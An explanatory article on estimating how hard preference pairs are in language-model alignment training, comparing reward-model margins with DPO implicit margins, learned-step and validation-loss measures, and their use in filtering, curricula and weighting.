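# Measuring how hard a preference pair is: signals from the model in training and scores from an outside reward model

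## Preference pairs, reward models and direct preference optimization

Developers first train a language model to continue text, and then train it further to produce responses that people like. Much of that second stage uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. Training on many of these pairs shifts the model towards responses like the chosen ones.

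Some preference pairs are harder to learn from than others. A model may rank one pair in line with its label early in training and still rank another against its label at the end. This difficulty can be estimated from the model's behaviour in training or from a separate, ready-made reward model, which scores responses and is meant to reflect how much people would like them. It takes experiments to find out whether either estimate picks out wrong labels, whether the two agree, and which helps training more. Most of the experiments so far used open models from 2024 with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and their results hold for models of that kind.

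### A pair and its labellers

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used Reddit posts as prompts and short summaries of them as responses. In one post, a woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14 and that she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law when they go to look at dresses. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together. Summary A covers her doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, which is a single sentence, she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law.

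Four labellers chose A and three chose B. Summary A contains a mistake, since the woman never says outright that she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of the post. The researchers picked this example from ten contested ones to show the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than most. But they usually collected only one label per comparison. If only one of these seven labellers had judged this pair, there would have been a three in seven chance that the training example recorded B as the chosen response. Only the labeller's own confidence rating, on a 9-point scale, would have distinguished that example from one on which everybody agreed.

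Labellers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time across the training data. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest.

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so models now do much of the work. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads the prompt and both responses and picks the better one. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, as the labeller. A reward model can also label pairs by scoring both responses and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. These labels always agree with the reward model's scores, so those scores cannot reveal its mistakes.

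Three datasets recur in the experiments:

- OpenAI's summarization dataset, often called TL;DR, is the source of the wedding example and holds 64,832 human comparisons of summaries.
- Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH) contains conversations with an assistant in which people marked the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies.
- UltraFeedback supplies prompts; in the versions that Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, used, the responses come from language models and the labels from a reward model called ArmoRM.

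### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard account of how preference labels arise is a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes. A labeller who compares two responses then prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

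The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With a gap of 0, each response is equally likely to be labeled as preferred. With a gap of 1, the better response gets the label 73 percent of the time, so 27 percent of labels are wrong. The share of wrong labels falls to 12 percent with a gap of 2 and 5 percent with a gap of 3. The wedding pair, at four votes to three, would have a gap of about 0.29 (the logarithm of 4/3), though seven votes are too few to estimate it precisely.

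This is the theoretical reason to expect margins to track labelling accuracy. If the model holds, labels are more reliable when the gap is wider, so anyone who could measure the gap would know how far to trust the label.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many wrong labels remain in careful human work. Two independent labellers agree when both pick the better response or both pick the worse. If every pair had the same gap, 72 percent agreement would mean that each labeller picks the better response about 83 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. Real gaps vary from pair to pair, which can only raise the share of wrong labels implied by the same agreement rate. So on Bradley-Terry assumptions, at least one label in six in the summarization data favours the worse summary.

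Those assumptions are fairly strong. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from a more general score for each pair of responses, equal to the log-odds that one beats the other. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which that score is the difference between two separate numbers, one per response. So if A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A must beat C 88 percent of the time, and Bradley-Terry can't represent a group of labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish seven people who are all unsure from a group in which four firmly want coverage and three firmly want accuracy, because both produce a small gap between the two responses' numbers.

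The true reward is hidden, so in practice any margin comes from a trained reward model, whose scores may be on the wrong scale. Anthropic's researchers checked the scale of their own preference models (their name for reward models) in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response against the gap in score, and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very well. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident: people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the gap predicted. But each model was tested on the kind of data it was trained on. A reward model trained on other data may not be as well calibrated, so a gap of 1 between its scores may not mean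 that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time.

### Training a reward model

To train a reward model, researchers run the Bradley-Terry formula backwards: they take the labels as given and look for scores that make those labels probable. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarize and added a layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), and $r_\phi$ for the score of a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The loss, averaged over the dataset, is

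$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The quantity inside the brackets, the chosen score minus the rejected score, is the explicit margin. It is negative when the reward model scores the rejected response higher. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the margin, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 2 therefore means little by itself, but a margin can be converted to odds. They treated a gap of 0.5 as odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a probability of roughly 62 percent, that the higher-scoring summary is preferred.

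### Direct preference optimization

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model is a means to an end. A second stage of training adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of itself from before this stage. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, the aim is

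$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's response probabilities have drifted and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, begins from a known result about the policy that solves this problem exactly:

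$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Even a rough estimate of $Z(x)$ takes a lot of computation, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt.

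Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The Bradley-Terry model uses only this difference, so there is no need to compute $Z(x)$.

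What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which anyone with both models can calculate from their response probabilities. The implicit margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Write $\rho_w$ for the log ratio of the chosen response, that is, its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, and $\rho_l$ for the log ratio of the rejected one. The implicit margin is then $\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)$, and the DPO loss puts it where the reward-model loss had the explicit margin:

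$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big].$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the penalty for drifting from the reference model remains, but is now implicit in the comparison with that model.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42. After some training, the policy gives them −35 and −47. The log ratios are then +5 and −5, the implicit margin is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the policy in effect assigns the label a probability of 73 percent. The margin depends only on how far the policy's preference between the two responses has moved from the reference model's, not on the raw preference itself. When training starts from the reference model, every pair therefore begins with an implicit margin of exactly 0.

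In theory, the explicit and implicit margins should end up equal. Huang and colleagues derive this from the equation for $r(x,y)$ above. Subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for the other shows that the implicit margin of a perfectly trained policy equals the explicit margin of the reward it was trained towards. In practice, training stops well short of that, and the reward model that supplies the explicit margin may not match the labels the policy learned from.

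The two losses have the same form, so the same numbers apply to both. The last column gives the pair's weight in the training update. For DPO, this is the weight in Rafailov and colleagues' gradient formula, without the constant $\beta$.

| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the label | Loss | Weight in the update |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
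| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair that the model ranks against its label with a margin of −3 gets about twenty times the weight of a pair that it ranks correctly with a margin of +3. This is what training should do if the label is right, but if the label is wrong, it pushes the model strongly away from a correct ranking.

### What a difficulty estimate is for

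That weighting is one reason to estimate which pairs are difficult before or during training. A developer can use the estimates in several ways.

The bluntest way to handle very difficult pairs is to remove them. Lin and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues (2025) do this, attributing the harm from such pairs to the model's limited capacity. A developer who wants to keep every pair can instead use a curriculum, which orders the pairs, usually from easy to hard. Lin and colleagues train their reward models this way, arguing that easy pairs have cleaner labels but do not by themselves prepare a reward model for the harder comparisons it will meet later. Weighting multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that depends on the pair's estimated quality, so doubtful pairs count for less but stay in the training data.

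Some relabelling methods flip the preference label when the two responses score close together. Others replace the binary label with a soft label, a probability such as 0.6, so that training does not keep increasing the margin between nearly tied responses.

None of these is safe by default. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels in which their annotators had low confidence, the reward model got worse, so those labels were still useful, though less so than the confident ones. A pair can be difficult because its responses are close in quality, because its label is wrong, or because the model is too weak to distinguish the responses. A filter meant to remove wrong labels will also remove close pairs whose labels are right.

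## What "difficulty" can mean for a preference pair

Papers on preference data use the word "difficult" for at least four properties of a pair. The two responses may be so close in quality that people cannot agree on which is better. The model may learn the pair late or not at all. The label may be wrong. Or training on the pair may change the model a great deal. These properties often occur together, but a pair can have any one of them without the other three.

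### Four properties with one name

Imagine a small model that has finished DPO training with $\beta$ set to 0.1. In most of its training pairs, the chosen response was the longer one. Its developers then score four pairs that it has never seen, with these invented results:

| Pair | People who prefer the chosen response | Step at which the model learned the pair | Implicit margin (chosen minus rejected) | Size of the update |
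|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two pancake recipes | 52% | 40 | +3.0 | 1 |
| A multiplication | 99% | never | +0.1 | 1 |
| The capital of Australia | 4% | 40 | +3.0 | 1 |
| A letter in French | 98% | 60 | +0.5 | 15 |

A pair is *close* when the gap between the true rewards, $|r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l)|$, is near zero, so that about half of all people would choose each response. Both pancake recipes work, and the chosen one is slightly longer because it ends with a tip about the pan. The label is barely right, but the model still learned the pair early because longer responses usually won in its training data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. Ten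 reward models gave the pair an average margin of 0.0027. Lin and colleagues are referring to closeness when they treat annotators' confidence scores as the true measure of difficulty.

A pair is *late* when the model needs many training steps to rank it as labelled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the learned step, the earliest step after which the implicit margin of a held-out pair stays above 0.4. In the multiplication pair, the prompt is 417 × 386, the chosen answer is 160,962 and the rejected answer is 160,862. Annotators would rate this pair as easy because anyone with a calculator will agree with the label. But a model that cannot multiply cannot tell the answers apart, and the margin never exceeds 0.1.

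Even this definition depends on the training set-up. A margin of 0.4 requires a log-ratio gap of 4 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but a gap of 40 when $\beta$ is 0.01, the value Gao and colleagues used in their alignment runs. They also define a "difficult example" as one whose validation loss, which they use in place of the learned step because it takes less compute, reaches a chosen quantile of the dataset. If that quantile is the median, half of any dataset counts as difficult, however clean and simple the data is.

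A label is *wrong* when $r^*(x,y_w) < r^*(x,y_l)$, meaning the rejected response is better. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is a friendly paragraph about Sydney, and the rejected response is the single word "Canberra". Nearly everyone would reverse the label. But the mistake follows the pattern of the other training pairs, where the longer response is chosen, so the model learned it as quickly as it learned the recipes. A search for pairs the model finds hard will therefore miss it. Labelling mistakes that follow no pattern are much more likely to be late pairs.

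A pair is *influential* when training on it would change the model a lot. With $m$ for the implicit margin, the size of the update that one pair contributes under DPO is

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \rVert = \sigma(-m)\,\lVert \nabla_\theta m \rVert .$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight from the previous section, which is high when the model ranks the pair against its label. The other factor measures how strongly the margin responds to a small change in the model's parameters. In the French pair, a user asks in French for a long letter of complaint. The chosen letter is in French and the rejected one is in English. People agree on the label and the model learned it early, but the margin is still only 0.5. The two letters share almost no text, so hundreds of words add to the gradient. The multiplication pair has a higher weight (0.48 against 0.38) but a far smaller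 update, because its answers differ in one digit and the contributions of the text before that digit cancel exactly.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for small margins on the basis of influence, but they consider only the weight $\sigma(-m)$ and not the other factor. A large update is also not always useful, since the label may be wrong.

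Influence depends on the training setup more than the other properties do. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data and overlooking the model, the training configuration and the objective. The criticism fits methods built on outside reward models better than it fits Gao and colleagues, who explicitly tie difficulty to the model's capacity. For example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the weight of a pair with a log-ratio gap of −10 from 0.73 to 0.52, even though the pair and the model's probabilities stay the same.

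Swapping the labels of a pair also shows how different these properties are. Closeness stays the same, but a wrong label becomes right. The margin changes sign, so the weight goes from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(m)$, which for the Australian pair is a rise from 0.05 to 0.95. That pair hardly affects this model with its wrong label, but correcting the label would make it one of the most influential in the dataset.

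In real data the properties are correlated, which probably explains why papers switch from one to another. Close pairs are mislabelled more often than clear ones, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, reach the same conclusion by adding a random error to the reward gap. An error of −1.5, for example, reverses a gap of 1 but not a gap of 3. A single ranking can also mix the properties. When Gao and colleagues sorted one dataset by validation loss, a correctly labelled addition of two long numbers ranked around the 60th percentile, and they judged some of the pairs at the very top to be mislabelled.

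### Signed margin and reward distance

Most difficulty estimates start from a margin, and papers differ on whether to keep its sign. The signed margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The reward distance is the absolute value of that margin, so it doesn't depend on which response was labeled as chosen.

Here are three pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1, where the log-ratio gap is $\rho_w - \rho_l$ from the DPO loss:

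| Log-ratio gap | Signed margin | Loss | Reward distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| +10 | +1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| +1 | +0.1 | 0.64 | 0.1 |
| −10 | −1.0 | 1.31 | 1.0 |

The loss falls as the signed margin rises, so for a single model the two always rank pairs in the same order, with the pair at +10 easiest and the pair at −10 hardest. By reward distance, the pairs at +10 and −10 are equally easy, and the hardest is the pair at +1, whose responses the model barely distinguishes. A pair whose label the model confidently contradicts is therefore easy by distance but hard by loss, and the gap widens as the model's confidence grows. A pair at −30 would have a loss of 3.05, more than twice the highest in the table, but its distance of 3 would make it the easiest pair there.

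Reward distance suits measuring how close two responses are in quality, because neither the distance nor the closeness depends on the label. It also works on unlabelled pairs. The signed margin is better for finding pairs that the model learns late or that are labelled wrongly, since both properties depend on which response the label favours.

The choice makes no difference when every margin is positive. This happens when the same reward model labels and scores the pairs, as ArmoRM did for the UltraFeedback data that Huang and colleagues used. Lin and colleagues use a LLaMA model to label their randomly sampled pairs, but one of their comparison methods measures the distance with another reward model, TextEval-Llama3.1-70B, so some margins can be negative. To start with clear pairs, that method puts those with the largest distances into the first stage of the curriculum, but these also include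 pairs where TextEval scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

Wang and colleagues kept the sign of the margin, which let them separate close pairs from mislabeled ones. They trained ten reward models on the same data, averaged the ten margins for each pair, and called a pair incorrect if the average was below 0 and ambiguous if it was near 0. About a quarter of the training pairs in Anthropic's HH dataset fell below 0, even though the reward models had trained on them. One of these pairs, about how to study efficiently for a test, averaged −5.86. A refusal to give out a singer's home address, paired with a response that supplied one, averaged +9.16. Both would count as clear and easy by reward distance, which ignores the sign. "Incorrect" is still a guess, since a negative margin may also mean that the reward models are wrong.

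Huang and colleagues deliberately ignore the signs of the reward model's margin and the language model's implicit margin. In one of their pairs, ArmoRM had scored an incorrect answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, so the label was wrong, and the implicit margin was −5.5. With the signs kept, the margins differ by 11.7, and a method that looks for pairs with much left to learn would rank this one near the top. Without the signs, they differ by only 0.7, so the pair looks already learned and the bad label stays out of the selected data. Ignoring the signs would also exclude a correctly labeled pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way, even though the model should train on it.

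Qi and colleagues' argument for small margins does not quite match their procedure. They point out that the weight $\sigma(-m)$ approaches 1 for very negative margins, then set negative margins aside as a sign of inverted preferences. Among the remaining pairs, those with margins near 0 have the highest weight, and the model is also least certain about them. But a footnote makes clear that they rank the pairs by signed margin, so the most negative margins come first. Their main experiments used only the first 10 percent of the ranking. If a quarter of the margins were negative, as Wang and colleagues found with their reward models on HH, that 10 percent would consist entirely of pairs that the scoring model ranks against their labels. The method would then not be selecting borderline pairs, though it may still work well in practice.

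### Whose model, and what kind of score

Papers often contrast "external" signals with "implicit" ones, as Deng and colleagues do. The words answer different questions. "External" tells where a signal comes from: some model other than the one in training. "Implicit" describes its form: a log ratio, not a reward model's explicit score. Either source can supply either form, which gives four combinations:

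| | Explicit score | Implicit log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training, or copies of it | Lin and colleagues, "internal evaluation": the reward model in training scores the remaining pairs between stages. Wang and colleagues: ten reward models trained on the same pairs | Huang and colleagues: the current policy. Gao and colleagues: copies trained on half of the data. Lin and colleagues, "implicit evaluation": the policy's own log ratios |
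| Another model | Lin and colleagues, "external evaluation": TextEval-Llama3.1-70B. Huang and colleagues: ArmoRM. Deng and colleagues: an outside reward model | Deng and colleagues: small models trained on a sample of the data. Qi and colleagues: a ready-made DPO model and its reference model |

Implicit margins normally all start at 0, so sorting the pairs before training requires margins from another model, one that has already moved away from its reference. Gao and colleagues get one by first training copies of the model, which takes a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues train small models on a random sample of the dataset and use them to choose data for larger ones. Their method falls between the rows of the table, because the small models have seen some of the same data but are not copies of the model in training.

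Qi and colleagues take margins from a DPO model based on Llama 3 that other researchers had already trained, with its earlier checkpoint as the reference. They use these margins to choose training data for a different Llama model and for a reward model built on Gemma. They see this as an advantage because one ranking can be used for many models.

It also weakens their theoretical argument. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ describes an update to the model whose margin is $m$. When a new model starts DPO from its own reference, every pair has a weight of 0.5, whatever its margin under the Llama 3 model. A small margin in one model can predict a large update in another only if the same pairs turn out to be hard for both. That may well be roughly true, but it needs separate evidence. Gao and colleagues tried something similar by ordering the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model by the losses of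 3-billion-parameter copies. This order helped somewhat, though slightly less than one based on the losses of 7-billion-parameter copies.

The implicit form also has more than one definition. SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model and defines the implicit reward as $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The same policy can therefore give one pair a positive margin under DPO and a negative one under SimPO. For example, training may have raised the probability of the chosen response but left it less likely per token than the rejected one. The SimPO margin is then negative, but the DPO margin can be positive because it measures change from the reference model.

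These distinctions matter for interpreting experiments in which one signal beats another. Lin and colleagues' internal and external evaluation both use explicit scores, so a difference between them comes from the choice of scoring model. That includes model size, since the outside model has 70 billion parameters and the models in training have 2 to 32 billion. Their external and implicit evaluation differ in both source and form, so a gap between those two could come from either.

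## Signals from the model being trained

All internal signals start from the scores a model gives to preference pairs, which anyone training the model can record along the way. These signals need no extra human labels, and they come from that model or close copies of it. But the model changes as it learns, so a pair's score depends on when it is measured, and above all on whether the model has already trained on that pair.

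### Scoring pairs the model has not seen

Training on a pair pushes the model towards that pair's label, whether the label is right or wrong. A score taken afterwards mixes what the model learned from other pairs with what it memorized from this one, and the memorized part has no bearing on difficulty. Suppose a mislabelled pair has an implicit margin of −1.0 under a model trained only on other pairs. Its loss is 1.31, so it counts as hard. After several passes over the pair itself, the margin may have risen to +0.5 and the loss fallen to 0.47. That is below 0.69, the loss at a margin of zero, so a search for hard pairs would now miss the bad label.

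The order of the data causes another distortion. If the model trains on one pair at step 50 and a similar pair at step 700, the first will probably look easier because the model trained on it sooner. For this reason, Gao and colleagues compute the learned step only on held-out pairs.

Wang and colleagues found negative average margins among their own training pairs, so memorization is not always complete. Scores on training pairs therefore carry some information, but a score alone is not enough to tell how much of the disagreement training has already removed.

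Even with a random split, the model may score a response it has already trained on. If a dataset has several pairs for the same prompt, some can land in the training part and others in the part to be scored. Splitting by prompt avoids this.

### Reward distance, recomputed at each stage

The internal evaluation that Lin and colleagues use as a comparison method gets held-out scores without setting any data aside. It works on a reward model in training, whose parameters after $k$ stages are $\phi_k$. The signal is the reward distance under the current parameters:

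$$d_k(x, y_1, y_2) = \lvert r_{\phi_k}(x,y_1) - r_{\phi_k}(x,y_2) \rvert.$$

Before each stage, the current reward model scores all the pairs it has not yet trained on. It then trains on the pairs with the largest distances, taking a quarter of the original dataset each time. After three rounds, only the last quarter remains, so it needs no sorting. Each pair is held out when the model scores it, because the model has not yet trained on it.

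The repeated scoring takes $N + \tfrac{3}{4}N + \tfrac{1}{2}N = \tfrac{9}{4}N$ pair evaluations for a dataset of $N$ pairs, against $N$ for an outside model that scores everything once. Lin and colleagues estimate computation by multiplying the number of evaluations by the size of the scoring model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores 2.25 times as many pairs therefore needs about a quarter of the computation of their 70-billion-parameter outside model, and that advantage would disappear at around 31 billion parameters. They warn that finer curricula make computation grow exponentially, but their own way of counting gives growth that is close to linear, with ten stages taking $5.4N$ evaluations.

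The first pass is the weak point because a new reward model is a language model with an untrained scoring layer on top. Unless it has had some earlier preference training, its first distances are close to arbitrary and the first quarter is close to a random draw. In later passes, the model's learned biases start to affect which pairs it trains on. If it learns to favor longer responses in the first stage, it will give large distances to pairs that differ a lot in length, and those pairs will make up the second stage. As with any reward distance, a pair that the model confidently ranks the wrong way still counts as easy.

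Distances from two passes are also hard to compare, since the scale of the scores can change as the model trains. Lin and colleagues rescaled the distances to between 0 and 5 for a plot of the four stages. The most common distance fell from near 5 in the first stage to near 0 in the last, with little overlap between neighbouring stages. This pattern is mostly a result of the method sorting pairs into stages by their distances.

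### The implicit margin and the cold start

A DPO policy can supply a difficulty signal without a reward model. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) ranks pairs by the log-ratio gap $\rho_w - \rho_l$, which is the implicit margin without the factor $\beta$. Leaving out $\beta$ changes the size of the margin but not the ranking. Computing the gap takes one forward pass per response through both the policy and the reference model, which DPO training already does.

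Before training, however, every margin is 0 because the policy is still identical to its reference model. The pairs about the capital of Australia, the pancake recipes and the multiplication from the previous section would all have a loss of 0.69, so a developer can't use this signal to sort the data. This is called the cold start problem. A few training steps help only a little, since the first small margins depend heavily on which pairs the model happened to see.

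Ko and colleagues train the policy on all the original pairs in round 1, because no aligned model is available yet to rank them. In rounds 2 and 3, they keep the 70 percent of original pairs with the largest margins and replace the rest with new pairs made from the policy's own responses. The policy writes several responses to a prompt. The one with the highest implicit reward becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. These labels agree with the policy's margins by construction, so they can't correct its mistakes.

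After each round, the trained policy becomes the new reference model. This sets every margin back to 0, and the cold start would return each time if the method did not look back at earlier rounds. Write $\Delta_1$ for the margin that round 1 produced, measured against the original model, and $\Delta_2$ for the margin that round 2 added on top. Round 2 ranks the pairs by $\Delta_1$. Round 3 uses a weighted average,

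$$m_3 = 0.7\,\Delta_2 + 0.3\,\Delta_1,$$

which Ko and colleagues introduced so that the quirks of a single version of the policy would matter less. The price is that the older versions have to stay in memory.

This average can rank pairs differently from their total gain. Suppose one pair gains 20 in round 1 and 2 in round 2, while another gains 4 and then 10. The first gains more in total, 22 against 14, but the second ranks higher because its score is 8.2 and the first's is 7.4. A pair that the policy learned thoroughly at the start can therefore drop in the ranking just because it had little left to gain.

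SeRA also scores the same pairs that the policy trained on in round 1, so memorized labels inflate some of the margins. Round 2 adds a feedback effect, because a pair that is not selected gets no direct training in that round. Its $\Delta_2$ will therefore tend to be small, and it is likely to be left out again.

The rankings are fairly stable. Ko and colleagues compared the selected sets using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in either. It was at least 0.83 between different models (TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters, Pythia with 2.8 billion and Mistral with 7 billion), at least 0.74 between different training losses, and 0.90 on average between rounds. Two random selections of 70 percent of the pairs would score about 0.54. A similarity of 0.83 means that about 91 percent of the pairs selected with one model are also selected with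 the other, compared with 70 percent by chance. The feedback effect may account for some of the agreement between rounds, but it can't explain the agreement between separately trained models.

### Learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues use the implicit margin too, but take care to hold pairs out. Their basic measure is the learned step. With $m_t$ for the implicit margin after $t$ training steps, this time including $\beta$, it is

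$$\text{LS} = \min\{\,t : m_{t'} > 0.4 \ \text{ for all } t' > t\,\}.$$

The condition "for all later steps" excludes temporary rises in the margin. Suppose a held-out pair has margins of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 at steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. Judging by these five readings, its learned step is 300, because every later margin is above the threshold. The 0.5 at step 200 doesn't count, because the margin falls back below the threshold at step 300.

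To test whether a pair's learned step reflects the pair itself or only the training run, Gao and colleagues tracked 300 UltraFeedback test pairs across 40 runs. They trained four models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, on ten different subsets of the data each. Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948, and the order of the pairs was similar across runs. They conclude that examples have an underlying difficulty, which makes it possible to discuss difficult examples without first defining difficulty.

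That conclusion goes a little further than the experiment supports. The runs differed in model, random seed and subset, but the subsets all came from the same kind of data. The order could also be stable because some pairs fit the dataset's dominant patterns and others don't, in which case the same pairs would be easy for any model trained on that data. Telling the two explanations apart would require training on a different dataset and checking whether the order stays the same.

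The easiest pairs in another of their datasets, Argilla's 7,000-pair mix, make the second explanation plausible. The three pairs with the lowest loss for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had unrelated prompts, about paraphrases, missing spaces between words and a line of dialogue. In all three, the rejected response is written in the voice of an excited toddler, with giggling and bouncing. A model can get these pairs right by learning to reject giggling, whatever the prompt. One of the three pairs with the highest loss reverses the pattern, with a gushing chosen response about World Cup tickets and a rejected response that is just "Yes." Holding pairs out of training doesn't solve this problem, because the same pattern appears in both the training and held-out pairs.

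The learned step is also expensive, because the model has to score every held-out pair after every update. For 60,000 pairs and 948 steps, that would be about 57 million evaluations. Gao and colleagues therefore use the validation loss as a cheaper stand-in. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the model on the first half with DPO, and another copy on the second half.
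3. Let each copy score the half that it did not see, and record the DPO loss of each pair.
4. Repeat with two new random splits, which makes six trained copies and three losses per pair.
5. Average the three losses, and rank the pairs from lowest to highest.

With $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ for a pair's margins under the three copies that did not train on it, the result is

$$\text{VL} = -\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\log\sigma(m_1) + \log\sigma(m_2) + \log\sigma(m_3)\big].$$

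The 60,000 pairs now need only 180,000 evaluations. The six copies each train on half of the data, so training them takes about as much compute as three ordinary runs. Using these copies also solves the cold start problem, since they have moved away from the reference model before the real training begins. Gao and colleagues report that reproducing their method on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 8 hours of computing on H100 chips.

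Average validation loss ranked the pairs in a similar order to average learned step, the measure it stands in for. Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.9258, 0.9227, 0.9336 and 0.9283 for the four models. The sets of difficult pairs, taken as the top half by either measure, also overlapped heavily.

Correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 are high enough to justify ranking pairs by the measure that needs less computation. They are weaker evidence that either measure captures difficulty in any wider sense, because both are calculated from the same margins. One records when the margin rises above 0.4 and stays there, and the other depends on how large the margin is at the end of training. The correlations are also between averages over several runs, which smooth out noise, so the two measures may well agree less closely in any single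 run.

The measures can still disagree on individual pairs. A pair whose margin levels off at 0.39 and one whose margin ends at −5 both have no learned step, but their losses are 0.52 and 5.01. Conversely, two pairs with the same final margin have the same validation loss even if the model learned one at step 50 and the other at step 900. Averaging also gives a lot of weight to a single bad score. If the three copies give a pair margins of +2, +2 and −4, two of them rank it correctly, but its average loss is 1.42. It therefore counts as harder than a pair that all three copies rank incorrectly with a margin of −1, whose average loss is 1.31.

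Gao and colleagues also compared the rankings across Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found that pairs that are easy for a smaller model are likely to be easy for a larger one. For the largest model, however, they counted the 81.3 percent of pairs with the lowest losses as easy. A pair picked at random would be easy for that model about four times in five, so some of this overlap is expected by chance.

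### How length gets into the margin

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the log-probability of the response is the sum over its tokens. The log ratio is therefore a sum as well:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Longer responses have more terms, so small changes have more chances to add up.

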